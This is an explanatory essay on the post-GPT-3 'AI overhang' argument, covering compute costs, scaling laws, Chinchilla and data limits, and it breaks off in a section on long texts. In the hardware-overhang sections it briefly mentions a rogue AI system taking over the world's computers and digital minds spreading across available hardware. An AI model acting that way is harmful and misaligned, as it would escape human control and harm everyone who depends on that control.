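# The "AI overhang" argument after GPT-3, and whether to make it in public

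## GPT-3, scaling laws and the meaning of "overhang"

In July 2020 the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones argued that the largest technology companies could already afford language models 100 to 1,000 times bigger than GPT-3, the biggest then in existence. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Jones considered several technical obstacles and doubted that most of them would prevent such models from being built. Companies were held back mainly because executives did not yet think language models were worth a billion dollars. If one company changed its mind, AI abilities might jump within months, with almost nobody ready for it. Jones called this situation an overhang.

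### GPT-3

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, described its model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training. That was ten times as many as any earlier "non-sparse" model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text. Its predecessor, GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion.

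GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in scale. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design, except for one change to how the network relates distant parts of a text, and the same training task, predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). They made the model bigger, gave it more text and trained it for longer, on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages.

The resulting model could pick up a task from its prompt. Given a few worked examples, such as English phrases with their French translations, GPT-3 would continue the pattern without further training. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that it was mostly absent in GPT-2. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 scored 4%, while GPT-3 scored 14.6% with no examples in the prompt and 29.9% with several.

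Results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, bore directly on whether larger models were worth their cost. One earlier record-holder was twice the size of another but scored only 1.5 percentage points higher, and some researchers had concluded that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was the wrong approach. GPT-3 then beat the old record of 68% by eight points with no examples, and reached 86.4% with a few. Brown and colleagues also reported that GPT-3 still struggled with some reading-comprehension tests and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. On Natural Questions, it scored well below the 44.5% achieved by a specialised model that could look up documents as it answered.

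The paper attracted little attention at first. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta of its API, which let approved outsiders send text to models in the GPT-3 family and get text back. Many of them published the results over the summer.

### Training compute and scaling laws

"Bigger" is a loose word for a model, since a developer can add parameters, or text, or both. Training compute combines the two. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* works out the figure for GPT-3. Each token costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter on the way through the network. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

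6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

Researchers at the time often measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years on a machine running at one petaflop/s. GPT-2 took only tens of petaflop/s-days, so training compute, like parameter count, rose about a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

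OpenAI had some reason to expect that the step would be worthwhile. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published earlier in 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had trained many models, from tiny ones up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each. Loss measures prediction error, and it is low when a model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. The measurements fell on smooth curves. A scaling law is the formula fitted to such a curve, which predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or its training compute. In the simplest case, where data and computing time are plentiful, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5%.

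A 5% cut per doubling is a small gain. After ten doublings, a model would be about a thousand times larger and still have roughly 60% of the original loss. But the gains were regular, so a laboratory could train small models cheaply, fit the trend and estimate how well a very large one would perform before paying for it. OpenAI did roughly this. The GPT-3 paper credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with initially predicting that a giant language model would show continued gains. GPT-3 also tested the law, and Brown and colleagues found that the trend held, with small deviations, over another hundredfold increase in compute.

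A scaling law predicts only a model's loss, but people want to know whether the model can write a program or answer a legal question. The scaling hypothesis makes a much bolder claim about such abilities. Its best-known statement is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern Branwen wrote in response to GPT-3. Branwen argued that once researchers have a design they can apply fairly uniformly, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Branwen contrasted this with a weaker version, ascribed to the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, in which researchers must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece, rather as if rebuilding a brain, and can scale up each piece only after that.

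Rohin Shah's summary of Branwen's essay in the Alignment Newsletter explains why predicting text might produce something like general ability. His example is a sentence about a man who has six eggs and finds fourteen more. Being able to add helps a model predict the number that comes next. But such sentences are rare, so learning to add reduces the average error only slightly, and a model will learn it only after making the easier gains. Shah measures these gains in bits of error per character. With an alphabet of 64 characters, random guessing has an error of 6 bits. Knowing which letters are common reduces that to 4 or 5, and knowing which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. Humans reach perhaps 0.7, though that figure is very uncertain. Most of what people would call intelligence lies in the last fractions of a bit, which only very large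 models with very large datasets could reach.

The weakness of this reasoning is that the network might have to be impossibly large, or need more text than exists. Branwen admitted to having found the idea unconvincing for years for reasons like these. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because the abilities appeared at a cost a company could afford. Even so, as far as Branwen knew, nobody had predicted in numbers where few-shot learning would appear, and nobody could say what the next large fall in loss would bring. Jones's argument needs evidence that bigger models would predict text better and evidence about what they would then be able to do. In mid-2020 there was good evidence for the first, but much thinner evidence about the second.

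### Hardware overhang, the older sense

Before GPT-3, people who think about the future of AI had used the word "overhang" for at least ten years, with a different meaning. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a common argument that cheap, fast computers would bring human-level AI within decades, and that this AI would then rapidly improve itself. Sandberg's summary of their conference talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), focuses on what is in short supply when the first such system arrives.

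If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford. They will have little left over for a second copy, and further progress will have to wait for more computers. If instead the algorithms are the hard part and researchers take decades longer to find them, computers will keep improving in the meantime. When the missing insight comes, many machines will be far more powerful than the program needs, and their owners will immediately be able to run a great many copies, or very fast ones. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". On this argument, pessimists about software should expect AI to come late and very abruptly.

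Others took up the idea under slightly different names. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in a 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion. *Why we need friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes digital minds that spread across the available hardware until they outnumber humans, perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software.

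Chess is simple enough that its hardware overhang can be measured. *Measuring hardware overhang*, posted on the forum LessWrong by a user called hippke in August 2020, estimated how well a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, would have played on old computers. Hippke simulated 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8 played slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs, limiting how many positions it could examine, and then used old benchmarks to match each speed to a year. Stockfish 8 fell to the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion of the 1990s, at about the speed of a desktop PC sold in 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. The hardware overhang was at most a little over ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

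The figure is rough. Hippke held memory constant, which makes the oldest machines look better than they were, and a chess program built on a neural network did much worse on slow hardware. Still, it illustrates the older sense of "overhang". The computers of 1994 were good enough, but nobody yet knew how to write the program, so a rich backer could not simply have paid for one.

### Jones's sense

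In late July 2020 a LessWrong writer known as orthonormal published "Developmental Stages of GPTs", an essay on where this line of models might lead. The essay offered one small reassurance, that such development "at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang". This is reasonable enough in the older sense of "overhang", because if powerful systems arrive while they are still expensive to run, there is less idle hardware for them to spread across.

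Jones replied the next day and was not reassured. Jones defined an overhang as a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI (AI that would change society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did) for quite some time but haven't "because no-one's realised it's possible". Once someone realises it, the resulting AI is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones feared that the world was already in an overhang and that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger.

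Jones used "overhang" differently from Shulman and Sandberg, who imagined a world with plenty of computers but no method for building AI. Jones thought OpenAI had already published the method, the chips were on sale, and companies had the money. When a hardware overhang closes, one finished system becomes millions of copies, whereas Jones described a single training run that produces a much stronger system than any before it. A good name for this is a "spending overhang", because companies could pay for far larger training runs but had not chosen to. Jones's definition requires transformative AI, but the argument that follows is about models a hundred or a thousand times the size of GPT-3. Whether those would be transformative depends on the scaling hypothesis, and Jones left that question open.

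Writers still use the term inconsistently. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses the older term, "hardware overhang", in a passage about whether Google or DeepMind would choose to invest, which is the subject of Jones's post. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* page groups Jones's post and the chess study under one label, along with a later post whose title proposes a taboo on the phrase.

In a 2021 comment, Branwen distinguished several kinds of overhang. Branwen argued that GPT-3 had used up one of them, the gap between what earlier language models cost and what a modest industrial research budget could cover. Going much further would take far more money, though still only about a tenth of what a drug company loses on a failed drug. Branwen listed other overhangs that remained. The price of computing keeps falling, so the same sum buys more each year. Engineers can compress a trained model so that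 it runs on much less hardware. And a rogue AI system might take over the world's existing computers, which is close to what Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. Jones's argument concerns a larger version of the first overhang, the gap between a research budget and the resources of the whole company.

A persuasive essay might help close a spending overhang, because that takes a decision by a few executives, whereas closing a hardware overhang takes a discovery, which persuasion can't produce. If belief really was the only thing missing, Jones risked supplying it by saying so in public, and setting off the jump the post warned of. But the money and the chips would still have been there if Jones had stayed silent, and if some company had worked it out alone, everyone else would have been unprepared for the result.

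## How Jones calculated that a 100-fold jump was affordable

Jones makes the argument in a short post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, mostly through back-of-the-envelope sums that compare what a much larger GPT-3 would cost with what big technology companies already spend. Nearly all the inputs are round numbers, and a few are inconsistent with each other, so the arithmetic is worth redoing.

### The budget

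Jones estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost about $5 million, and guessed from OpenAI's size and the length of the GPT-3 paper's author list that labour cost perhaps another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, such as data centres. Their combined spending was $120 billion a year, which Jones rounded down to $100 billion. A model 100 times larger, at "$1bn or more", would cost about 1% of that.

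Adding three companies' budgets together makes the jump look slightly more affordable than it was, because the companies would not pool their money. For one company, $1 billion was 2.5% of its yearly total, or 5% of its research budget. That is a large sum, but companies did make bets of this size. Jones's example was Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, which was raising rounds of $2 billion for a product much further from the market.

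A company that could afford the jump would still need a reason to pay for it. One reader commented that few people inside Google could approve spending even $15 million, and at least one of them would have to believe in a large market for GPT-3. Another asked whether there was a better than 30% chance that Google was right to hold back. Someone replied that, even granting the 30%, a company would be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the other 70%, the chance of being first with a "world-changing trillion-dollar technology". On those numbers the bet is worth $700 billion. Even a 1% chance would be worth $10 billion, ten times the outlay, so the exact odds hardly matter. The argument depends on whether the technology would really be worth a trillion dollars and whether the first company to build it could keep much of that value, and nobody in the exchange had evidence on either.

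### Two prices for computing

Jones worked out two prices for a petaflop/s-day of training compute. The first uses the V100, the Nvidia chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Jones took its price as $10,000 and its speed as 30 teraflop/s (30 × 10^12 operations a second), and charged the whole cost of the chip to a single year:

1,000 teraflop/s ÷ 30 teraflop/s ≈ 33 chips

33 chips × $10,000 ≈ $333,000

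$333,000 ÷ 365 days ≈ $900 per petaflop/s-day

Jones rounded this to $1,000. That figure leaves out electricity, networking and buildings, which makes it too low, but a chip lasts longer than a year, which makes it too high.

Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an article for the cloud-computing company Lambda, estimated that training GPT-3 on rented chips would cost $4.6 million, close to Jones's $5 million. Li assumed that each V100 ran at 28 teraflop/s and rented for $1.50 an hour. At that speed, one chip would need 355 years to train GPT-3. The rent works out at about $1,300 per petaflop/s-day.

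For the second price, Jones used a gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, which cost about $1,000 and could reach 125 teraflop/s with its tensor cores. Tensor cores are circuits that do only matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. Eight cards supply a petaflop/s for $8,000, or about $22 a day over a year, which Jones rounded to $25.

So the second price is one-fortieth of the first. A factor of about four comes from counting the tensor cores, which the V100 also has but the first calculation leaves out. Li gives their peak speed on that chip as 112 teraflop/s, which would bring the V100's price down to about $245 per petaflop/s-day. The remaining factor of ten is the difference between what Nvidia charged data centres and what it charged gamers, which Jones attributed to monopoly.

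The $25 price assumes one card running at full speed. Jones treated it as a floor and did not suggest that anyone could train a model so cheaply. At that price GPT-3 would have cost about $90,000, and Jones suspected that other bottlenecks got in the way, "or GPT-3 would've happened much sooner". Li notes that tensor cores are in theory eight times as fast as ordinary full-precision arithmetic, but that programs using them usually run less than twice as fast for image models and up to four times as fast for some language models. Memory also limits speed. GPT-3's parameters alone fill 700 gigabytes, and the largest single graphics chip then held 48, so a training run has to split the model across many chips that constantly exchange data.

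### What 100 times and 1,000 times would cost

Jones used "larger" to mean more training compute. Jones wrote that a GPT-3 successor 1,000 times larger would need 10 trillion tokens of text, based on the rule that data grows with the square root of compute. GPT-3 used 300 billion tokens, and the square root of 1,000 is about 32, which gives roughly 10 trillion. By the same rule, a 100-fold jump in compute means about ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The meaning of "larger" matters when checking the forecast, because a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters might have used much more or much less than 100 times its compute.

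With GPT-3 at about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, the two prices give these costs for a single training run:

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Cost at $1,000 each | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,600 | $3.6 million | $90,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 360,000 | $360 million | $9 million |
| About 275 times GPT-3 | 1 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.6 million | $3.6 billion | $90 million |

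Jones uses the $1 billion figure for two very different jumps. Early in the post, $1 billion or more buys a model 100 times larger. Near the end, Jones writes "1000x - 1 ZFLOPS-day per model, $1bn per model". A ZFLOPS-day is 10^21 operations a second for a day, or a million petaflop/s-days. At $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, that does come to $1 billion, but it is only about 275 times GPT-3's training compute. Jones seems to have rounded GPT-3's compute down to 1,000 petaflop/s-days.

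The slip has little effect on the claim that a 100-fold jump was affordable. A run that size costs $360 million at Jones's high price, or $500 million if his $5 million is multiplied by 100, so $1 billion leaves plenty of room for staff and failed attempts. To get 1,000 times GPT-3 for $1 billion, however, a company would have to pay about $275 per petaflop/s-day. A V100's cost would be close to that only if its tensor cores ran at full speed all year, which they wouldn't. At Jones's high price, 1,000 times GPT-3 would cost $3.6 billion, which Google could have paid but which is well beyond a Waymo funding round.

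### What GPT-3 probably cost

The whole calculation depends on the $5 million figure, which later work suggests was too low. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a late 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. Jones's figure is at the very bottom of that range. Li's $4.6 million was a deliberately low estimate, based on the cheapest long-term rental Li could find.

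Estimates like these vary a great deal with the method. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* uses the purchase price of hardware, on the grounds that on-demand cloud prices are a poor guide to what the original developer paid. Its estimates are often ten times lower than those from other sources. Jones also started from the purchase price but charged all of it to one year, which brought the result close to a rental price.

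Cottier's central estimate implies a price of about $3,300 per petaflop/s-day, three times Jones's high price. At that price, a 100-fold run would have cost $1.2 billion, with a range of $500 million to $3.3 billion across Cottier's interval. The central figure is consistent with Jones's "$1bn or more", but not with the claim that $1 billion would buy 1,000 times GPT-3, which would have cost $12 billion at the same price.

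The final training run is also only part of the cost. A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* objected that researchers train a model many times with different settings. Another replied that OpenAI seemed to have trained the full-size GPT-3 only once, since it had found a flaw in its data but decided that a second run would cost too much. Scaling laws made a single attempt less risky, but training the small models used to derive them also cost money. Rethink Priorities estimates that all the computing for GPT-3, including experiments and trial and error, cost $49 million (with an interval of $15 million to $130 million), about four times the cost of the final run.

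T5, an earlier Google model, had a similar ratio. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) estimates that one run of its largest version cost well over $1.3 million at list prices, and that the whole project, with two or three such runs and hundreds of small ones, may have cost $10 million. If spending on experiments had grown in proportion to the cost of the final run, a 100-fold successor to GPT-3 would have cost nearly $5 billion in computing. Spending on experiments could have grown more slowly, since a laboratory can keep testing ideas on small models, but the total would probably still have been more than $1 billion.

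Jones's guess about labour looks too high. Rethink Priorities estimates that a typical project to build a model like GPT-3 spent $1.7 million on salaries, excluding benefits and hiring costs, or about a sixteenth of its spending on computing. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* finds that research staff made up 29–49% of the development cost of later, much larger models such as GPT-4. Either way, Jones's total of $15 million for GPT-3 was probably too low by a factor of three or so.

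The price of training was also falling quickly. Rethink Priorities estimated that when Meta trained its own copy of GPT-3 in 2022, the final run cost only about $1.7 million, partly because a newer Nvidia chip did much more computation per dollar. At that rate, a 100-fold run would have cost $170 million, several times less than two years earlier.

### Beyond 1,000 times

Jones described the last part of the post as "straight-up theorycrafting". Jones thought it plausible that a model 1,000 times the scale of GPT-3 would be obviously better than humans at a wide range of economic work. If it were, investors would need no further persuading, and investment would grow until the largest models took up a substantial fraction of the world's output. In theory, this left room for another 1,000-fold increase, up to about $1 trillion for a single model.

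Jones doubted that existing markets could raise so much for one project. Competition would probably reduce the profit on each model before spending reached that level, weakening the incentive to build the next one. But AI that transformed the economy might create companies worth $100 trillion, or governments might take over the funding. Jones cited the Apollo programme as a precedent, since it took a share of American output equivalent to about $1 trillion in 2020.

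In a more extreme case, a model at 1,000 times the scale of GPT-3 might design better algorithms and chips, so that progress would no longer depend only on how much people chose to spend. Jones compared this to the "slow takeoff" described by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even that would be much faster than growth at the time, when the world economy took about 25 years to double.

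If the model could not challenge humans, Jones expected growth to fall back to the pace of hardware improvement in the 2010s, leaving the world with "something that's merely HyperGoogle". The post therefore forecasts that companies could build models of a certain size on existing budgets, not that they would go on to build a trillion-dollar one. What happened next would depend on how capable those models turned out to be.

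The confusion over $1 billion also affects this part. If 1,000 times GPT-3 cost $3.6 billion, another factor of 1,000 would cost $3.6 trillion at constant prices, so $1 trillion would be far too little.

### The predictions

Jones later regretted not having made more concrete predictions. The post gives no probabilities, but it does contain several claims specific enough to check:

- **Capacity.** Technology companies could already pay for a model with 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, which is about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
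- **Who and how much.** GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger at "Google, Facebook and the like".
- **When.** This would happen on "timelines measured in months". In a comment nine months later, Jones took 18 months to be the most that phrase could mean. Counted from the post, that runs to the end of January 2022.
- **What follows.** If a model 1,000 times larger clearly beat humans at much economic work, spending would keep climbing towards a substantial share of world output. If it did not, growth would slow sharply.

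The first claim can be true even if the second and third are false, because companies can leave money unspent for years. In that case, the spending overhang would persist. Jones's costings also assume a year-long training run, so a company that wanted to finish within 18 months would have had only about six months to decide, buy its chips and get them working together.

How abrupt such a jump would have been depends on the trend it is compared with. Jones assumed training compute was doubling every 3.5 months. At that rate, the largest runs would have grown about 35-fold in 18 months and 100-fold in just under two years, so the predicted jump was only slightly faster than the trend. Later analysis with more data put the doubling time closer to six months. At that rate, compute would have grown only eightfold in 18 months and taken more than three years to grow 100-fold.

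### Cotra's slower path

The same month, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was circulating a much longer report on a related question. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative model, using the human brain and evolution as guides to how much compute it might need. To get a date, Cotra also had to assume how fast companies would raise their spending on the largest training run.

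Hadshar quotes Cotra's reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra thought it quite likely that some company would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. She assumed that spending on a single run would reach $1 billion by 2025, which she described as doubling about every six months. After that, she assumed it would double every two years, reaching $100 billion in 2040, and she eventually capped it at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

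Cotra agreed with Jones that the money was available. She noted that Microsoft and Google's parent each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each. The $1 billion in Jones's post was therefore at most 2% of any one company's cash. Cotra also thought companies would spend up to a few hundred million dollars on the strength of promising research results, even with little revenue, but for spending to reach $100 billion she assumed, much as Jones did, that the prospect of a transformative model would be the incentive. Her figure for Apollo, 3.6% of a year's US GDP, comes to about $750 billion in 2020, fairly close to Jones's $1 trillion.

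Jones expected a run costing around $1 billion within months, or by early 2022 at the latest, while Cotra's projected spending reached that level about three years later. Her forecast was still fairly bold. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with strong track records gave a median of $35 million for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, which actual spending had passed by 2023. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged Cotra pretty close on the growth of spending.

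Jones's lower bound for the price of compute in 2020 was roughly the price Cotra expected in 2025. Her forecast, as revised in 2022, allowed for the discounts that large companies get and works out at about $23 per petaflop/s-day in 2025.

Cotra also had a reason to doubt that companies could overlook anything very valuable at this price. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she told Filan (2021) that she had given less weight to the possibility that a transformative model was already cheap to train. A billion dollars is "something that a lot of people have lying around", she said, and if that were enough, she would have expected someone to have trained one already. At $30 billion, she was indifferent about whether someone would have done so.

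This argument is about transformative AI, so it does not rule out a 100-fold larger GPT-3 that was merely useful. It does count against the most alarming version of Jones's claim, in which the larger model would change the world but nobody has built it. Jones's answer is that nobody has realised it is possible, which is part of the definition of an overhang. That was easier to believe in July 2020 than it would be later, because GPT-3 had been public for only two months and companies had had little time to react. But one would also expect silence from Google and Facebook if their engineers knew of some obstacle that money could not remove.

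## What could have stopped a much larger model

Jones listed obstacles that money might not remove. The scaling laws might break down. Models might handle only short texts, or developers might run out of text to train them on. A company might be unable to buy enough chips or make them work together. Competition might wipe out the profits, and the finished model might cost too much to run. Jones thought most of these obstacles could be overcome and gave each a few lines. The scaling laws deserved more space, because if they broke down, a company could spend its billion dollars and get very little for it.

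### The predicted breakdown

Kaplan and colleagues found that if a developer divides compute sensibly between model size and text, loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. For the jumps Jones had in mind, that gives:

100^−0.05 ≈ 0.79

1,000^−0.05 ≈ 0.71

100 times the compute cuts the loss by about 20%, and 1,000 times cuts it by about 29%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

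In Section 6.3 of the same paper, Kaplan and colleagues point out a contradiction between their compute law and their data law. The compute law assumes that a developer spends most of any increase in compute on a bigger model. The amount of text grows only as compute to the power 0.26, so a model trained with 100 times the compute sees little more than three times as much text. The data law gives the lowest loss that any model can reach with a given amount of text, whatever its size or training time. If text grows that slowly, this limit falls only as compute to the power of roughly −0.03. The loss predicted by the compute law starts above the limit but falls faster, so it eventually drops below the lowest loss that the data law allows.

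Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than three times the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. They expected their scaling laws to fail at or before that point. They also conjectured that it might be where a model has extracted all the reliable information in language, in which case there would be no overhang worth worrying about.

They warned, though, that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction because it is very sensitive to the exponents. Putting the paper's rounded constants back into its formulas gives a crossing near 10^5 petaflop/s-days, about 30 times GPT-3's training compute.

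Jones mentioned the 10^4 figure in the post but added that "more likely I'm misunderstanding something". In the comments, a reader asked whether GPT-3 was already almost at the limit, citing nostalgebraist, a blogger who had drawn attention to the contradiction. The reader thought a radically larger GPT was possible but would be limited by data rather than compute. Jones found it strange that nobody else had picked this up, and suggested that the limit might be the information in language itself, or only the information in passages of 1,024 tokens, the length Kaplan's models had read. Jones leaned towards the second explanation, without much confidence.

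Gwern Branwen replied that the crossing point was very vague and might lie anywhere from 10^4 to 10^6 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 was still on the curve, and its context window was twice as long, which had probably moved the crossing further out. Branwen concluded that the crossing might lie beyond the 100- to 1,000-fold jumps under discussion. That doesn't quite follow from the range, because its upper end is only about 275 times GPT-3's training compute.

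OpenAI returned to the problem that autumn in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which leaves it unresolved but says the compute curve should bend near the crossing until it runs along the data limit. In *the scaling inconsistency*, nostalgebraist compares the training data to a quarry and the model to a machine for extracting stone. A bigger model is a better machine. While the machine is inefficient, improving it is the easiest way to get more stone. Once it gets nearly everything out on the first pass, the only way to get more is to find a bigger quarry. The full-size GPT-3 already seemed close to that point.

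A slowdown in improvement would be much less serious than a complete stop. Even at the slower rate of −0.03, 100 times the compute would cut the loss by 13%. A developer who increased the amount of training text faster than Kaplan's recipe called for could cut it further.

### Chinchilla and the trillion-parameter model

In December 2021 DeepMind described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's smaller models, up to 7.1 billion parameters, fell roughly on a straight line, but that Gopher was noticeably off that line on many datasets. Either Gopher had not trained for long enough or the trend was bending.

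Three months later DeepMind had strong evidence that Gopher was undertrained. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance of size and text in three ways. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which gave the lowest loss for its compute. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each, which produced a valley with the best size at the bottom. And they fitted a single formula for loss to all the results:

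loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the penalties for having too small a model and too little text.

All three methods gave nearly the same answer, that parameters and text should grow about equally. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text, while Hoffmann's gives about 3.2 times as much of each.

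To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%.

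The old rule was largely a product of how Kaplan's team ran and measured its experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the result partly on the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much the training program changes the model at each step. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. Most of the team's models were also very small. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) later reproduced Kaplan's result by copying several of the team's settings, including a warm-up period of 1.57 billion tokens for every model and a parameter count that leaves out the last layer.

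This also removes most of the contradiction in section 6.3. If text grows as the square root of compute, Kaplan's data limit falls as compute to the power −0.0475, almost as fast as the compute law. The two lines are then nearly parallel and don't cross at any scale a company could reach. This estimate is rough because it combines fits from two papers, and Hoffmann's results still showed a slight bend at high compute. But the lines crossed at three times GPT-3's compute because Kaplan's recipe gave big models too little text.

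The new balance changed how a much larger training run would look. The table applies three rules to GPT-3's successors: Kaplan's, the square-root rule that Jones used, and Hoffmann's estimates for models of different sizes.

| Training compute | Kaplan | Jones | Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times GPT-3 | 5 trillion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 1.75 trillion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 0.5 trillion parameters, 10.5 trillion tokens |
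| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 27 trillion parameters, 1.9 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion parameters, 9.5 trillion tokens | 1.6 trillion parameters, 33 trillion tokens |

People had been expecting enormous parameter counts. A commenter on Jones's post quoted Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, who said after talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that even a 1-trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for anyone with less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, over 300 times what GPT-3 used. If the same trend held, a 100-trillion-parameter model would need about 4 million times GPT-3's compute. Plans for such models no longer made sense, at least for designs that use every parameter on every token. But a company could now get a better model for the same budget, and it would be cheaper to run.

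### Finding enough text

Jones took the square-root rule from the same section of Kaplan's paper. It describes how fast text has to grow to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training text instead of general patterns. The rule is closer to Hoffmann's than to Kaplan's recommended recipe, so Jones was nearer the truth than the best published advice of 2020. But Jones's 10 trillion tokens for a 1,000-fold run is about what Hoffmann's rule requires for a 100-fold run, and a 1,000-fold run would need more than three times as much.

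Jones doubted that the supply of text would be a problem. The world's 130 million books alone would contain more than 10 trillion words, or about 14 trillion tokens at the 1.4 tokens per word in Kaplan's dataset, and books are a small fraction of what people write. But most of the books were not stored on a server in a form that a company could use.

In *the scaling inconsistency*, nostalgebraist was much more pessimistic. GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens, and the whole of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, came to 410 billion, which "might as well be" all the text in the universe. nostalgebraist therefore argued that training on text alone would not stay productive much past GPT-3, and that a cleverer GPT-4 would have to learn from images and other media too. A commenter disagreed, saying that the code-sharing site GitHub also contains bug reports, arguments and even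 banned books, so a model could learn a good deal about the world from it.

The 410 billion figure was misleading because it covered only the text left after OpenAI's filters had cut 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes. Other developers filtered differently and collected far more. In 2024 Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using about 120 times GPT-3's compute. The next year Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them written by earlier models. So developers turned out to be able to find or generate enough text for a 1,000-fold run.

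Developers had to work to get more data, though. In late 2024, when several new models had fallen short of their developers' hopes, Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* gave a shortage of new high-quality data as one explanation. By then companies had taken most of the easily available data from the web and had begun paying publishers for more. Some of the discussion about running out of data also relied on unreliable numbers. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* notes that a widely read post by nostalgebraist used the values from Hoffmann's third method, which Epoch AI found to be poorly fitted.

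Lack of text would not have stopped a company in 2020. Under Kaplan's scaling laws, a training run with 100 times GPT-3's compute needed only about 1 trillion tokens, and DeepMind had more than that within two years. The resulting model would have had ten times too many parameters and been trained on a tenth of the text that was best for that much compute. Its capabilities would still have jumped, but by less than the same compute could have achieved.

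### Long texts, running costs and competition

GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at a time, or a few pages of text. Its attention mechanism compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Jones thought models were unlikely to be able to process a whole novel at once without a new design.

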